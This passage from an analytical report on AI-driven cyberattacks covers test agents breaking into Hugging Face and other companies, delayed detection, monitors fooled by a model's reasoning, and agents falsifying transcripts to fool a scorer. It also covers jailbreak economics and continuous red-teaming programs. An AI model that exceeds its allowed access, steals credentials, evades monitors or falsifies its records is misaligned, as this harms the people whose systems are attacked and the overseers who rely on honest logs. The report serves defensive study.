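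Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within about two days, but OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents. OpenAI had the transcripts, the network records and earlier warnings, so it should have been better placed to identify the source. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

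The July 19 alert was also partly luck. It was triggered by the agents' activity against OpenAI's own systems, and that activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Willison, OpenAI learned of the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found during its investigation, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because of the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover what they had done elsewhere.

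OpenAI's earlier failure was more in judgment than in detection. Its tools raised an alert on June 27, and responders correctly traced it to the test, but the test continued. After the July 5 alert, they treated the incident as a software problem, removing the immediate weakness and resuming testing two days later, although an agent could still find another route. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how extensively the agents were communicating.

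Anthropic took much longer to discover its incidents. It discovered the first three about three months after the earliest one, and the January incident in August, about seven months after it happened. The two organizations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed anything. The software registry's automated security removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but by then the model had obtained credentials.

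Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Sampling is a poor way to find events as rare as these six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

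Reviewing every transcript can still miss an incident. In Anthropic's tests, a new monitor that reads transcripts after the fact caught all the incidents except the Mythos 5 one, which it would have missed because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new real-time monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior in tests. These tests used known incidents, so they don't show how well the monitors would detect unfamiliar ones.

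Speed also matters after detection. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, but commercial models refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that a fuller analysis did. If a company had replaced only those credentials, the intruder could have kept using the rest.

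### The missing evidence on jailbreak search

None of these cases shows that criminals run automated searches for jailbreaks like those in the experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the relevant safeguards themselves, so their models had no classifier to defeat. People manipulated Claude in the espionage campaign, and the attackers in the Symantec case used a jailbreak prepared in advance. The criminal in Deepwatch's account used a DeepSeek model, a family whose safeguards FAR.AI found easy to bypass.

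Criminals may have little reason to pay for a long search if they can run an open-weight model, steal access to a commercial one or copy a public jailbreak. This would change if the most useful models became available only with strong safeguards and the alternatives were too weak to substitute for them.

It is also possible that such searches are common but hard to see. Each attempt may look like one more refused request, and an attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts. If the search succeeds, the crime may leave no trace of how the criminal got the model to help. Developers have the best records, but they seldom publish enough detail to distinguish a person trying different wordings from a program doing the same thing. The lack of public cases is therefore only weak evidence that these searches are rare.

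The cases support some of the assumptions behind the experiments. Agents can keep attacking for a long time, as the Claude runs did for roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each. They can also change targets after a failure and pass discoveries to other agents. But the fact that an agent can persist in breaking into a server doesn't necessarily mean it can persuade a well-protected model to answer a dangerous question, because the two tasks have different defenses and give the attacker different feedback.

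### How often automated attacks happen

Nobody has a reliable count of these attacks. Honeypots, which are decoy systems, give a partial measure, because anyone who attacks one is probably a criminal or a researcher. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, launched a honeypot in October 2024 that looked like an ordinary, weakly protected server. Dropzone AI reports that the honeypot had logged more than 12.4 million interaction attempts by August 2025, and that only a small subset showed signs of AI. Almost all attacks of this kind apparently still came from conventional software at that time.

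That result is more than a year old, and the method may miss more agents as models improve. Palisade identified agents partly by planting instructions that an AI agent might obey and a conventional program would ignore. An agent with better resistance to prompt injection would also ignore those instructions. The honeypot also timed responses, which helps, but an attacker can slow an agent down.

Symantec's decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for exposed models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for configuration files. They suggest considerable interest in hijacking AI services, but ordinary scanning software could have sent nearly all of them, so the total is not a count of attacks directed by AI.

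Records of known criminals also make automated attacks hard to count. In an analysis of malicious activity, Anthropic reported 13,873 observations, all of which fit categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' techniques. The catalog has no category for an AI agent that directs an attack or changes plans on its own, so an analyst can record every technique correctly without recording that the attack was automated. The total also counts observations rather than campaigns, and a single campaign can produce many observations.

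News coverage is an even worse guide to the number of attacks. The hackerbot-claw campaign led to reports from several security companies, a warning to open-source developers and a trade press article, so counting articles would make one bot's campaign look like many separate attacks.

#### Silent and unaware victims

Companies often have reasons to keep an intrusion quiet, such as lawsuits, lost customers and the risk of attracting other attackers. More basically, victims can't report attacks they haven't noticed, as the Claude incidents show. The public learned of those intrusions because Anthropic, whose models caused them, searched its own transcripts. A criminal with similar records would have no reason to publish them.

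Accidental intrusions seem more common relative to deliberate ones than they are, because they are easier to document. OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct what their agents did, identify victims and publish the results. When a criminal runs the agent, investigators may have only the victim's logs, if the victim kept any. The prominence of laboratory accidents in the record is therefore weak evidence that laboratories cause most automated attacks.

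#### Who benefits from the reports

Most of the companies that reported criminal agents, including Symantec, Sysdig and Pillar Security, sell protection against attacks, and calling a case the first of its kind draws attention to their products. They also have the sensors and specialists needed to find these attacks, so ignoring their reports would remove much of the evidence. Reports are more useful when researchers separate what they observed from what they inferred, as Symantec did by making clear that the decoy had not executed the attacker's tools.

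AI developers have mixed incentives too. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta jokes that Anthropic was presenting the break-ins as proof that its models were better than OpenAI's. Even a powerful model's alarming behavior can be good advertising. But Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to notice intrusions for months, and it later withdrew an explanation that was more favorable to its models, which suggests that publicity wasn't its only interest.

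#### Inferring autonomy from logs

Defenders can see from a log that a program sent thousands of requests faster than anyone could type, but usually not who chose the target, whether a person changed the plan halfway through, or which model made the decisions. Hugging Face correctly concluded that an AI agent system had attacked it, but did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The attack came from OpenAI models running in a test with reduced safeguards, a possibility Hugging Face's disclosure didn't mention.

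Even full transcripts can mislead. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts to try to fool the benchmark's scorer. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately used. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, though they describe those agents as often unreliable.

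Investigators can show more firmly that an agent acted autonomously when they have its instructions, a complete record of its actions and the messages its operator sent during the attack. The Hugging Face and Claude investigations came closest to having all three, because the developers had access to most of this evidence. Symantec had the agent's instructions but no record of its actions, and investigators of JADEPUFFER had to infer the agent's independence from its behavior. In the hackerbot-claw case, investigators relied on the attacker even for the name of the model.

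## Who gains when finding flaws becomes cheap

The known incidents are too few to show whether automating the search for flaws helps attackers or defenders more, but theory gives some idea of what to expect. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. In their models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws, extra investment helped the attacker at first and the defender later.

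### Why attackers gain first

A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an invader can go around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example is the Maginot Line, which France built along part of its eastern border but did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap in 1940. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might have closed it.

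The software model works in a similar way. Attackers want zero days, which are flaws that a program's developers and users don't know about. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, attackers put in effort *A* and defenders put in effort *D*, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero days is

min(*N*, *A*) · [*N* − min(*N*, *D*)] / *N*.

The first factor is the number of flaws the attackers find, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defenders have missed. For a system with 100 flaws and two sides that search equally hard, the formula gives these results:

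| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides have found only a few flaws, they have rarely found the same ones, so the attackers can use nearly everything they find. Once the defenders have found most of the flaws, the attackers keep rediscovering ones they can't use. Attackers do much better if they search harder than the defenders. With ten times the effort, they have 90 zero days by the time the defenders have found ten flaws, and each flaw the defenders find after that reduces the number of zero days by one.

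In the model, the number of flaws is finite, nobody adds new ones during the contest, and each side finds flaws at random, independently of the other. A flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as a defender finds it. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed some of these assumptions, for example by making the two sides tend to find the same flaws, and still found the same basic pattern.

They treat better search tools as extra effort by both attackers and defenders, and call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. More search power helps attackers at first, but automated tools may also find the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the long run, defenders would win decisively if they could find most flaws in their systems faster than developers add new ones.

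The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defensive searching achieves little, because an attacker is unlikely to rediscover the flaws a defender found. Garfinkel and Dafoe's later model supports this conclusion when both sides have found few of the flaws. The value of searching in practice therefore depends on how close defenders are to finding most of the flaws and whether they fix the ones they find.

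### A simulated intrusion for $168

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports how two OpenAI models performed against the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI deliberately left a weak route in its earlier networks but not in this one, so the models had to find their own.

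Both models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

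GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It succeeded twelve times in a row, so its true success rate on this network is above about 78%, at 95% confidence. The models also built their own tools and tested hypotheses about the network, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

The conditions favored the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls but no security team, so the test doesn't show whether the models could have escaped detection. A setup error also gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models had no passwords but effectively started with a foothold in the network. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer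 ways in but also less to navigate.

The $168 is therefore the price of taking over an unmonitored network from inside it, and a real break-in could cost much more. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be able to do more than this test required. That is a reasonable claim about their ability, but a real company's security team might still catch them.

Progress has been fast. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a weakly defended network with a planted attack route, though it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category.

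A company could use the same ability to test its own network, and $168 is far less than it would pay a team of human testers. It would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse the work, which OpenAI offers only to approved security users. It would also have to fix whatever the model found, which the $168 doesn't cover.

### Flaws found, reported and patched

Anthropic has used Claude since early 2026 to search for flaws in open-source software, and AI systems run on much of that software too. Models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of flaw finding, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

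Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happens to the findings. On November 2, 2026, it stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it, so 37,966 is not a count of real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, and some of those may be false alarms.

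Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. On May 22, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 known patches, or 6%. The share has since doubled, but the backlog has tripled, from about 1,500 flaws to about 4,460. Over the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched a little over three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic stopped reporting. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic counts only the patches it knows about and some reports are wrong.

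#### Two weeks to find, months to fix

An AI model can now find a software flaw in hours. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search in which Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser, an average of one every 15 hours. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

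Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding one because people do most of the work. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, decide how serious it is, write a patch and check that the patch doesn't break anything else. Anthropic attributes the steep drop in the number of flaws from each stage to the next to this human effort. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic's counts show that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed, but they don't include how many days a typical patch takes.

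Anthropic's policy gave maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that the company plans to cut this to 30 days for the most serious flaws in January 2027. The shorter deadline makes sense if criminals would find the flaw within the month anyway. If they wouldn't, and the maintainer misses the deadline, publishing the details would reveal an unfixed flaw to them.

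Anthropic finds possible flaws faster than it can check them. Its *OSS Scanner* describes a free service, launched in October, that sends the model's reports to projects that ask for them, without human review. The company intends it for projects that already keep up with their serious reports. Maintainers get findings sooner, but they have to sort the real flaws from the false ones themselves.

Early results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, are poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine. So only 24% of the assessed reports were real flaws by curl's standards, compared with 94% of the candidates that outside firms reviewed. One project is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to assume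 that 94% of the roughly 31,600 candidates the firms haven't reviewed are real flaws.

VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, is generally scathing about Anthropic's project, pointing out that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September 8 and November 2 while the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger rose by just 15. This comparison is too harsh because most of those findings were unchecked candidates that no maintainer had seen, and the ledger lists only 217 fixes, compared with 629 in Anthropic's own summary.

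Attackers are known to have exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. The flaws may be of little use to criminals, or the patches may have arrived in time. Criminals may also have exploited more of them without anyone noticing.

#### When fixing lags behind finding

Over the same two months, the number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. If so, independent searchers find the same flaws fairly often, contrary to Rescorla's argument. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap helps defenders, but only because the model assumes that defenders fix whatever they find. When they don't, a criminal may rediscover a flaw the maintainer has known about for months.

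A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose defenders fix only a share *f* of the flaws they find before attackers can use them. If each side finds *x* flaws, the expected number that attackers can use is

*x* · (1 − *f* · *x* / *N*).

This peaks when *x* = *N* / (2*f*). If defenders fix every flaw they find, the peak comes when each side has found half the flaws, as in the table. If they fix 80%, it comes when each side has found about 63 of 100 flaws, and attackers still have 20 usable flaws after both sides have found them all. If defenders fix half or less, more searching by both sides always helps attackers. With 12% fixed, attackers would end up with 88 of the 100.

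The 12% in Anthropic's count will rise as maintainers work through recent reports, so it isn't a permanent value of *f*. The threshold of one half is more useful, because defenders reach the stage where easier discovery favors them only if they fix, in time, more than half of the flaws they find.

Some defenders probably gain when flaws become easier to find. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Those issues may be much less serious than the open-source flaws, but the company controls its own code and pays engineers to repair it, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

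Money can narrow this gap. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Claude credits for organizations that help maintainers, partly for patching flaws and automating that work. The credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but a maintainer still has to trust a draft enough to release it.

### What attackers have done so far

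Software makers have issued patches at record rates, but as late as November 3 British officials said they had seen no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The two statements are compatible. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that the attackers' tools gave them no capability that a typical criminal lacked.

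Criminals appear to be using AI mainly to exploit old weaknesses faster, often in organizations that have neglected basic security. Neither stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model covers this, because these flaws aren't zero days. Often a fix exists but the victim hasn't installed it. Finding more flaws doesn't help such a victim and may give it more updates to install.

Dave Chismon, a senior official at the same agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders can't use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal whose agent crashes a server by mistake loses little, but a hospital that lets an agent repair its servers could lose access to patient records, so it has to test and approve the agent's changes first.

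### Whether models run out of flaws

A program has a finite number of flaws, so defenders can in principle find and fix them all. An engineer who finds a missing check can fix the flaw by adding it. Jailbreaks, however, come from an effectively unbounded set of inputs, which corresponds to a very large *N* in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. As *N* grows, the expected number of zero days approaches *A*. In the limit, everything the attackers find works and the defenders' searching makes no difference. A developer that blocked jailbreaks one at a time would remain in this position however many it blocked.

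Developers instead try to block whole families of jailbreaks. Anthropic's comparison included 54 types of strategy, which suggests that there may not be very many families. If each family counts as one flaw, a developer might eventually find most of them.

Two of the model's assumptions still fit retraining poorly. The first is that a fix removes a flaw completely. A software patch normally does, but retraining only makes the attacks in a family less likely to work. The second is that nobody adds new flaws, but retraining changes the whole system and can weaken it somewhere else, as it did when Anthropic trained an AI model against injections in tool results. Software patches sometimes introduce flaws too, but they usually change a few lines whose effects engineers can trace.

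OpenAI's results fit this picture of incomplete repair. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5% in a few months. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 on average for a first success, instead of two or three. Making 12 attempts would be tedious for a person, but an automated attacker could do it in minutes unless the developer noticed and closed the account.

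Regression testing, in which a developer reruns old attacks on each new version, is the closest thing to checking a patch. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Like any static test, regression testing can't show whether retraining has moved the weakness somewhere the old attacks don't reach.

Closed models have the advantage that a retrained version reaches every user at once. Retraining gives only incomplete protection, though, while a software patch protects completely but reaches users slowly, and only if they install it. Which is better depends on how fast attackers move. Immediate replacement helps a great deal against criminals who exploit old flaws in systems whose owners haven't installed the available patches.

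The lesson applies directly to the ordinary software in a deployed AI system. It matters most for designs like CaMeL, whose security depends on an interpreter. An interpreter can be a small program with few flaws, so defenders can find most of them sooner than they could in a browser. Making flaws easier to find should make such designs safer, even if it never makes the model inside them safer.

### Attackers who don't need a jailbreak

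Many criminals can avoid the best safeguards by using an open-weight model. In September 2026, Scale AI gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. The prompts covered eight kinds of attack capability and used 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another model judged the replies and counted a reply as a violation if its purpose was to aid an attack and it was specific enough to act on.

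*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts, or about 810. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%, or at most 18 prompts each.

This was a static test with one message per conversation, so it is weak evidence of how well the closed models would hold up against an attacker that adapts. It probably also understates what someone could get from the open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train away the refusals behind the other 56%. Scale AI sells red teaming to AI developers and benefits when models seem to need it, but the gap between 44% and 1% is too wide for that incentive to explain.

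A model that doesn't refuse requests is useful to a criminal only if it is also capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated network called The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months before GLM-5.2. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

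A gap of four to seven months still leaves closed models well ahead, because their abilities are growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long.

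If the gap holds, defenders also have a deadline, because open-weight models will match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warns that the gap may not hold, since open-weight developers have yet to show that they can repeat the large jumps closed models made in April 2026. But clearing the backlog at the current pace would take nearly four years, far longer than the few months the gap would give defenders.

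Open-weight models are also cheap. A long run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. British officials say attackers' costs have fallen partly because of cheap, capable open models and people who illegally resell access to commercial models.

Open-weight models can also help an attacker search for ways around another model's safeguards. The agents in *Claudini* developed their methods on such models, and a criminal copy of Anvil would probably have to run on one.

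### When a tenfold rise in cost deters an attacker

Safeguards that can't stop an attack may still make it require more effort. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, such safeguards increased the number of messages Anvil needed by as much as 28-fold. Whether an increase like that prevents any crime depends on how much the attacker expects to earn and what alternatives they have.

A criminal who used a closed model to break into small companies would pay $168 per successful intrusion at AISI's median price. An open-weight model that cost $46 a run and succeeded one time in five would cost $230 per success. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through AISI's easier network, so that success rate assumes a weaker target or a somewhat better model. For simplicity, the criminal in this example pays only for the model, and failed attempts have no other consequences.

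One attacker expects to make $500 from each intrusion, perhaps by selling stolen passwords, while another seeks large ransoms and expects $50,000. The table shows their profit per successful intrusion when each picks the cheaper model.

| Situation | Closed model, cost per success | Open-weight model, cost per success | Attacker expecting $500 | Attacker expecting $50,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
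| Starting point | $168 | $230 | Makes $332 | Makes $49,832 |
| Safeguards raise the closed model's cost tenfold, and no open-weight model is good enough | $1,680 | None | Gives up | Makes $48,320 |
| The same safeguards, but the open-weight model is available | $1,680 | $230 | Makes $270 | Makes $49,770 |
| Victims' own defenses stop nine attacks in ten | $1,680 | $2,300 | Gives up | Makes $48,320 |

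The tenfold rise in the protected model's price deters the password thief only when there is no substitute. If there is one, the thief switches models and pays $62 more per intrusion, which raises the cost of the crime by 37%. The ransom attacker carries on in every case. To deter that attacker through price alone, defenders would have to raise the cost of every usable model about 300-fold from its starting level.

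In the last row, the closed model's cost also rises tenfold, but because of the victim's defenses. A company that detects and stops nine in ten intrusions makes every attacker pay for ten attempts, whichever model the attacker uses. The $230 substitute then costs $2,300, and the password thief gives up. Safeguards on a closed model can't achieve this while a good open-weight model is available, so the companies that criminals attack need their own defenses.

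Safeguards prevent more crime than the example suggests when the substitute is much worse than the protected model. If the open-weight model succeeded only once in 20 runs, each success would cost $920, and the password thief would give up. A developer's safeguards are therefore most useful soon after it releases a model well ahead of the open-weight ones, and they become less useful against this kind of crime as those models catch up.

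Reusing a jailbreak spreads its cost, just as sharing it does. If finding a jailbreak costs $10,000 and the thief uses it against 1,000 companies, it adds $10 to the cost of each intrusion. Making the jailbreak ten times as expensive to find adds another $90 per intrusion, which the thief can easily afford out of $332. If the developer blocks the jailbreak after ten intrusions, the thief has to recover $1,000 from each one even at the original $10,000, and loses money.

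## What continuous testing and monitoring require after release

A developer can make a jailbreak unprofitable by blocking it after ten intrusions, but only if the developer learns about it that quickly. Testing before release can't provide that information. Developers also have to keep testing their safeguards after release because, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST has proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Safeguards are still worth building, since the next successful prompt may be very hard to find.

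### A cycle to replace the single test

In place of one test before release, a developer can repeat these steps for as long as the system stays in service:

1. Retest after each change to the model, its tools or its safeguards.
2. Run an automated attacker on a schedule, because new attacks appear even when the system stays the same.
3. Watch live traffic for repeated probing, both within an account and across accounts.
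4. Rank the findings by how much harm they could cause and how soon.
5. Fix each weakness, or restrict the system until a fix is ready.
6. Confirm the fix with fresh attacks that played no part in developing it.
7. Report what testers attacked, how much effort they used and what still works, without publishing the attacks.

OpenAI's loop for Atlas already joins automated attacks to retraining. The other steps get less attention, and some are harder than they sound.

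Deployed systems change too often to test thoroughly every time. At the rate of change PromptArmor saw in connectors, a company that uses even a few dozen could see changes every day. A short automatic test is probably enough for a reworded description. If a connector gains permission to write data, the permission should stay off until a fuller test is complete.

For scheduled attacks, frequency can matter more than thoroughness. Suppose a developer tests every *T* days, and each test has a chance *q* of finding a given flaw. If the tests are independent, the flaw stays undiscovered for an average of

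*T* · (1/*q* − 1/2) days.

A flaw goes undiscovered for about 18 days on average with a monthly test that finds 90% of flaws, but for only about 10.5 days with a weekly test that finds half of them. The weekly test loses this advantage if it keeps trying the same attack techniques, because it will probably miss the same flaws every week.

Monitoring works better when it counts flagged requests per account than when it treats each request separately. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests. A customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests has only about a 1 in 5,800 chance of getting five flags, if the errors are independent. An attacker who triggers a flag on one attempt in ten would get five after about 50 attempts. But the errors aren't independent for a customer such as a virologist, whose ordinary work may repeatedly look suspicious. An attacker with many accounts can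 also stay below the limit on each, so the developer has to look for accounts that share payment details or send similar text.

### The parts of Anthropic's ASL-3 program

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a program that covers much of this cycle for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Part | How it works |
|---|---|
| Live classifiers | Smaller models read requests and replies and block dangerous material |
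| Later review of traffic | More powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks that got through |
| Access controls | Staff vet customers who need a model without the live blocks |
| Bounties | Researchers earn $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Threat intelligence | Contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen account keys |
| Rapid response | Engineers adjust the classifiers, often within 1 to 10 days, or redesign the defenses over weeks or months |

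The later review can use slower, more expensive models because no customer is waiting for an answer. Anthropic also runs its monitoring on the bounty systems. It knows participants there are trying to get past the classifiers, so it can count how many of them the monitoring catches, which it can't do with unknown criminals.

To test rapid response, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming by date. It retrained a classifier on variations of the older attacks and tested it on the newer ones. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date tests future performance better than a random split does, but the people who wrote the newer attacks had no chance to adapt to the retrained classifier. Retraining also raised the false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

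Even with these measures, Anthropic expects a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than 10–20% of days, or up to 73 days a year. Anthropic accepts this because it believes that a person without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, and that closing a jailbreak within days would interrupt the project.

This reasoning is plausible if each question depends on the result of laboratory work, but weaker if someone can plan ahead and ask dozens of questions in an afternoon. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is lower against threats that require little help. Its estimate also depends on how often new jailbreaks appear. If each public jailbreak lasts five days and one is available on one day in ten, a new one appears every 50 days. Automated search could shorten that interval.

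The program's deadlines may also be too slow for automated attackers, since Anvil needed at most two days to find severe biology jailbreaks. Anthropic reviews the whole safety argument at least once a year and reconsiders it before releasing a substantially different model or offering a new form of access. If the company learns of a change that could materially weaken the argument, a designated officer has 30 days to investigate and act.

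Anthropic considers a classifier outage that lets harmful answers through to be similar to a period when a jailbreak is public, but worse. Developers should therefore test how well their safeguards work and also check regularly that they are running. Such a check might have revealed the setting that switched off blocking and logging for Anthropic's contractors.

### Ranking jailbreaks by severity

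A continuous program can produce more findings than engineers can fix at once. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for ranking cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, informational, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers add up scores for four properties:

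- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth: how many different targets or offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill an attacker needs to use it.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain it.

Suppose a student finds a wording that gets a protected model to solve a beginner's exercise on SQL injection, and posts it online. The wording would score high for being easy to use and easy to find, but the solution is in any tutorial, so the capability gain is zero. Under the draft rules, a zero gain ends the scoring, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic gave this rating to a similar example taken from common tutorials. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks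 was rated CJS-4.

The total is a minimum. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to identify Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behavior gets a zero. Rating this way makes sense for setting priorities, but if several developers release equally capable models with weak safeguards, each can point to the others as evidence that a jailbreak of its own model adds little.

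0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a different scale, from 0 to 10, and bases 40% of the score on how many of the tested developers and models a jailbreak affects. The student's wording would get at least 4 out of 10 if it worked on every model. Anthropic's scale puts more emphasis on what an attacker gains from the jailbreak. A developer could use information about how widely a jailbreak works to decide whom to warn, and information about what an attacker gains to decide how fast to act.

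Neither approach considers what a particular system can access. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, has had the same problem. The US cybersecurity agency CISA no longer bases federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores. A newer method, which predicts the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, can give the same protection with an eighth of the repair work. Jailbreak rankings should likewise combine severity with the system's permissions and any evidence that attackers are using the technique.

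The article's author also wants an independent body to own the scale, because companies would otherwise grade flaws in their own products. The author is a founding member of a competing project, but the concern is fair because Anthropic drafted its scale just after a costly dispute over how serious one jailbreak was.

### How a reported jailbreak took Fable 5 offline

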